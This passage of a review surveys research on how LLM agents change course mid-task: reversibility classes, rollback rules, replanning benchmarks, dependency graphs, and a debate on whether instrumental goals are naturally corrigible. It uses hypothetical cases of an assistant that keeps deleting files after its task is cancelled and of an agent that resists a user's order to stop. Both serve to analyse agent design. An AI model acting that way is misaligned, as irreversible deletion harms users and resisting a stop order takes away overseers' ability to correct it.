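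The study leaves open how much of the difficulty came from changing course. The comparison agents never received the interruption, so their results don't show how often the same models would have succeeded with the full request from the start. The interruptions were also designed to keep the agent's earlier progress valid, so the study doesn't address what an agent should do about earlier actions it shouldn't have taken.

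### What an agent can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang argue that an agent's ability to change course depends less on how well it plans than on what it has already done. They sort actions into four classes.

| Class | What the agent can do about it later | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the action changed nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Undo it exactly | Creating a file |
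| Compensable | Make up for it, at some cost | Sending an email, which needs a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing affordable | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Their main theoretical claim is that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, no planner can satisfy that request in full. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but designers can easily miss that changing an agent's tools might help where a better model wouldn't. For example, no model can unsend an email, but a tool that holds emails for ten minutes before sending them might give the agent time to cancel.

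A second claim can overstate how many actions with unavoidable costs an agent will take. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and say that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ)n such actions. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. If one of an assistant's four tools makes payments and the others only read files, ρ is 0.75, and the formula predicts at least five such actions in 20 steps, even if the assistant makes only a single payment at the end.

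They also propose a rule for undoing work. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action it took that conflicts with the new request. It goes back to just before that action, reverses or makes up for everything it did from there on, and plans again. This is the latest point it can return to that removes the conflict, so it discards no more work than necessary.

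Suppose an assistant has looked up a recipe, made a shopping list, emailed the guests about an indoor dinner and booked a taxi for one of them. The cook then decides on a barbecue in the garden. The first conflict is the email, so the assistant keeps the recipe and the list and sends a correction. But the rule also undoes every action after the first conflict, so the assistant cancels the taxi, which the guest still needs. The rule is the best way of going back to a single point in a sequence, but an agent that knew which actions depended on which could do better by keeping the taxi.

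#### Tests with simulated tools

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three tasks that take 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The tools were simulated, and each new message contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

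| Response to the new message | Quality | Earlier steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the agent had the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Accept the message and carry on, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

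Going back to the first conflict gave results about as good as starting over and discarded far fewer steps, but it used about 17% more tokens. Someone who pays by the token might therefore prefer to start over, provided that undoing real actions has no downside.

The row for carrying on matters most for the dispute about plans, because an ordinary step-by-step agent does roughly this when it gets a new message. Carrying on did as well as the rollback rule when the user only added something (3.63 against 3.60), but worse when the user narrowed the request (1.92 against 2.72). This makes sense, because an addition often leaves nothing to undo. The rollback rule's advantage also depended on the model, and was only 0.03 points with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

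### Whether planning again helps

After an agent has undone any steps it needs to, it still has to decide what to do next. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied agents with explicit plans on 104 live-website tasks. The model listed subgoals, attempted each one, and checked whether it had succeeded. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could replan once, either continuing from its last success or discarding the whole plan. The main model was gpt-5-nano, which also judged the results.

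Replanning made the model's plans less like the ones people had written for the same tasks. When the model wrote its plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps it matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. When it used a formal planning language, that share fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from its plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an agent makes more workable plans once it has explored the site. Replanning also gives the agent another try at the task, which may account for part of the gain.

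Even with plans written by people, the agent succeeded at only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and it sometimes repeated a failed action several times. These agents often had a reasonable subgoal but couldn't work out which button to press, like Agre and Chapman's traveller looking for a suitcase.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on a different problem. A main agent gives parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while they run, so the situation may have changed by the time a subagent reports. In one of the 200 tasks, an old offer arrives after the agent has negotiated a purchase for $42 and saved the agreement. The agent should leave the agreement unchanged. In another, a subagent declines its share of a set of restaurant deliveries, and the main agent should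 reassign that share without changing the other routes.

For each such event, Zeng and colleagues listed what the agent should change, preserve, avoid and check again. They scored nine agents out of 100, giving equal weight to each agent's response and the outcome. The scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1, while a program written with knowledge of the correct responses scored over 96. The agents did worst with duplicate reports, where they averaged 8.6 and the right response is mostly to do nothing. Some of these low scores came from agents that ended the task before the report arrived, which counted as zero.

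All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time than when they arrived together at the end, averaging 26.0% and 29.7% respectively. Zeng and colleagues told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every report, but this raised scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased the number of calls to the model by 7.5% to 10.2%. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans. If the agents did, the harder part seems to be working out which earlier work a report affects.

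### Which finished work to keep

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a way to determine whether agents can be modelled as executing plans when their subgoals change mid-action. The agent keeps a graph of its task in which each node is a subgoal, stored with its result and the resources used to produce it. Edges link each subgoal to the others whose results it used. The agent also records which parts of the user's request it consulted at each step.

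Suppose the cook asks her assistant to prepare a risotto dinner for Saturday. It has finished five steps when she asks for gnocchi instead.

| Step | What it used | Cost | After the change | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out who is coming | The date | 10 | Keep | 0 |
| 2. Choose a recipe | The dish | 6 | Discard | 6 |
| 3. Work out quantities | Steps 1 and 2 | 3 | Discard | 3 |
| 4. Compare shop prices | Step 3 | 8 | Discard | 8 |
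| 5. Design a menu card | The dish | 5 | Patch | 1 |

The agent goes through the graph as follows:

1. It works out which part of the request has changed, which here is the dish.
2. It marks the steps that used this part directly, which are steps 2 and 5.
3. It follows the edges and marks every step that relied on a marked step. Step 3 used the recipe, and step 4 used the quantities.
4. It keeps every unmarked step. It patches a marked step if a cheap repair is enough, as with the name on the menu card, and otherwise does the step again.

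Preparing the new dinner takes 18 units, compared with 32 for starting again. If the cook had also asked for a wine suggestion, the agent would have kept all five results and added a sixth step. The taxi from the earlier example would also be unaffected, because it did not depend on the email.

#### Why the agent can't judge each step by itself

An agent might instead check the steps one by one to see whether the change affects them. This causes a problem at step 3, because the instruction to scale the quantities to the number of guests still applies after the dish changes, but the stored result is a quantity of rice.

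Chowdhury proves that a fixed rule based only on a step's own instruction can't both avoid out-of-date results and always find the repair that takes the least work. In a second plan, for example, the agent might have scaled quantities of drinks instead of rice. The instruction is the same and the cook has again changed the dish, so the rule must treat both results the same way. It either keeps the out-of-date rice quantities along with the drinks, or discards a list of drinks that is still good.

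The test results match the proof. On 188 artificial graphs, GPT-4o judged the steps one by one, reused 30 out-of-date results and recovered 28% of the possible savings. When it was also given the outcomes of the steps that each step depended on, it reused only two out-of-date results but still recovered only about half the savings. Chowdhury then asked the model only what kind of change the user had made, and used an ordinary program to follow the edges. This recovered all the savings and reused no out-of-date results, both with GPT-4o and with two other models. On a separate set of travel tasks, the method cost 43% less than starting again.

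These results depend on a complete record of what each step used. The test programs had one because Chowdhury generated every step with one recorded requirement, but agents that work on real websites rarely do. If the assistant chose a shop because the cook had no car but didn't record that reason, it wouldn't reconsider the choice when she borrowed one. Chowdhury suggests treating a step with unrecorded reasons as if it depended on everything, which is safe but wasteful.

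#### A short list against a long record

One of Chowdhury's smaller tests bears on whether an agent can decide what to do from the record. In 120 runs with GPT-5, the task changed partway through. Agents that kept their work and their full record passed 11% of the time, the same as agents that started over. Agents that kept their work but replaced the record with a summary of what was done and what remained passed 52% of the time.

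A list of what remains to be done is a plan, at least in the ordinary sense. The full record contained everything the agent had done, so the list's advantage probably came from leaving information out. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, and a step-by-step agent could perhaps learn to ignore old entries. But it is the best evidence here that a redirected agent benefits from an explicit statement of its current goal.

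### Subgoals that outlast their reasons

An agent's list of remaining steps can include steps that are no longer needed. Suppose an assistant starts deleting old files to make room for processing some photographs, and the user then cancels the photograph task. If the list includes "free up disk space" but not the reason for it, the assistant may keep deleting files and might delete something that nobody can replace.

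In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older designs for artificial minds with eight families of software for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems. Some of the specialised systems combine a language model with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, in the tradition that Bratman's work inspired. But they found none with a general set of rules for when to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend or abandon a goal, although older agent languages had rules for several of these. They distinguish such rules from a saved checkpoint, which lets an agent resume a task but doesn't help it judge whether the task is still worth resuming.

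Fan and Lan propose that an agent store each commitment together with its rationale, the conditions for continuing it and the events that should make the agent reconsider it. An assistant that was deleting files, for example, could then look up why. The proposal is untested, and Fan and Lan list ways it could fail, including agents that keep outdated commitments or switch back and forth. Their survey is also provisional, because they didn't aim to cover every system and no second person has independently checked their ratings.

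### Are subgoals naturally open to correction?

Some researchers think subgoals have a built-in safeguard. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that subgoals, which they call instrumental goals, differ in kind from final goals. They connect this difference with corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down.

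Their argument begins with someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has no cocoa powder, so she adopts the subgoal of getting some. Now she cares if the oven melts or the eggs break while she is out. She wants the cocoa only for the cake, so she has reason to get it without spoiling anything else the cake needs.

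In the restaurant version of the cake example, the chef's final goal is the restaurant's success. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he has reason not to waste ingredients or damage equipment. Other chefs are working towards the same goal, so he also has reason to put the eggs back where they can find them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for nearly every dish, so he leaves them free for the other chefs, whereas he would take them if he cared only about his own cake.

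Wentworth and Lorell's last and boldest suggestion is to build an agent with no final goal, whose highest goals have the same implicit limits as subgoals. Many different goals need similar resources, so an agent that did not interfere with those resources would mostly avoid obstructing others. It would also try to be predictable and easy to question.

One reader of the post objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, so their example is little evidence of how an agent would treat people who don't share its goals. This reader expected an agent with only instrumental goals to fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots. One author replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other subgoals across a wide range of final goals. Another reader pointed out that a chef's care for the kitchen does little for the cockroaches. If people's needs are unusual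 compared with those of most possible agents, an agent that respects what most goals require might still not protect people.

Others questioned the cooperation itself. A head chef who closes the restaurant to renovate it may help it succeed in the long term, but the other chefs can't cook in the meantime. In war or law enforcement, one side's subgoal is often to defeat the other's. One reader expected fixed limits on an agent's actions to be either too weak to prevent harm or so strict that the agent could hardly act, and preferred an agent that stops and checks with the person in charge when its actions might be unusually hard to reverse.

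The argument about the cocoa seems right, but it assumes the baker remembers why she wants the cocoa. The assistant that keeps deleting files has lost track of why it was deleting them, so its subgoal now works like a final goal. The argument describes how a subgoal should behave, but it doesn't establish whether a language model trained on many tasks will store its subgoals that way.

An agent could sensibly drop any subgoal that no longer served its final goal and still resist a user who wanted to cancel the whole task. A chef baking a cake for a restaurant will stop if the cake no longer helps the restaurant. But if a customer or an inspector tells him to stop while it still does, his loyalty to the restaurant gives him a reason to carry on. Wentworth and Lorell hope to avoid this problem by removing the final goal, but they describe a research programme and report no experiments.

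### When to stop and when to ask

The cook's guests called off the whole task, but users in the experiments only added, corrected or withdrew requirements, so there was always something left to do. The results therefore show more about how agents change course than about how they stop. An agent whose whole task was cancelled would have to stop its subagents too, and might still have to send apologies or cancel a booking before it finished.

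Stopping too early is also a problem. In a scheduling task that Zeng and colleagues describe, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent was still holding plans the main agent needed. Ending the run shut down the subagent, so the plans never arrived. A sensible stopping rule therefore has to cover what is still running as well as what the main agent is doing.

The case for asking the user is strongest just before an irreversible action. A sent email is hard to undo and a deletion may be impossible to undo, but asking beforehand takes only a little of the user's time. An agent could use Zhai and colleagues' classes to recognise when to ask, as long as somebody has labelled the tools correctly. A tool's class can change, since deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup.

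Ambiguous messages are another good reason to ask. In Chowdhury's travel tasks, the model misread ten of 150 reworded requests, and all ten used the phrase "that's more than I need". The user wanted a less detailed result, but the model treated the phrase as a change in preferences and discarded work it could have kept. An agent that asked about every message would be tiresome, however. If one message in 15 is misread, a question is worth asking only when a misreading would waste more than 15 times the effort of asking.

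Agents also need a way to ask for clarification. Aghzal and colleagues found that when a model had to name both an action and its target, about a third of its actions were invalid, often because it made something up when it was unsure. They recommend letting agents signal uncertainty or request clarification instead of always having to click on something. A quick test for when to ask would involve a trade-off between asking needless questions and missing necessary ones, similar to the trade-off with the filter override.
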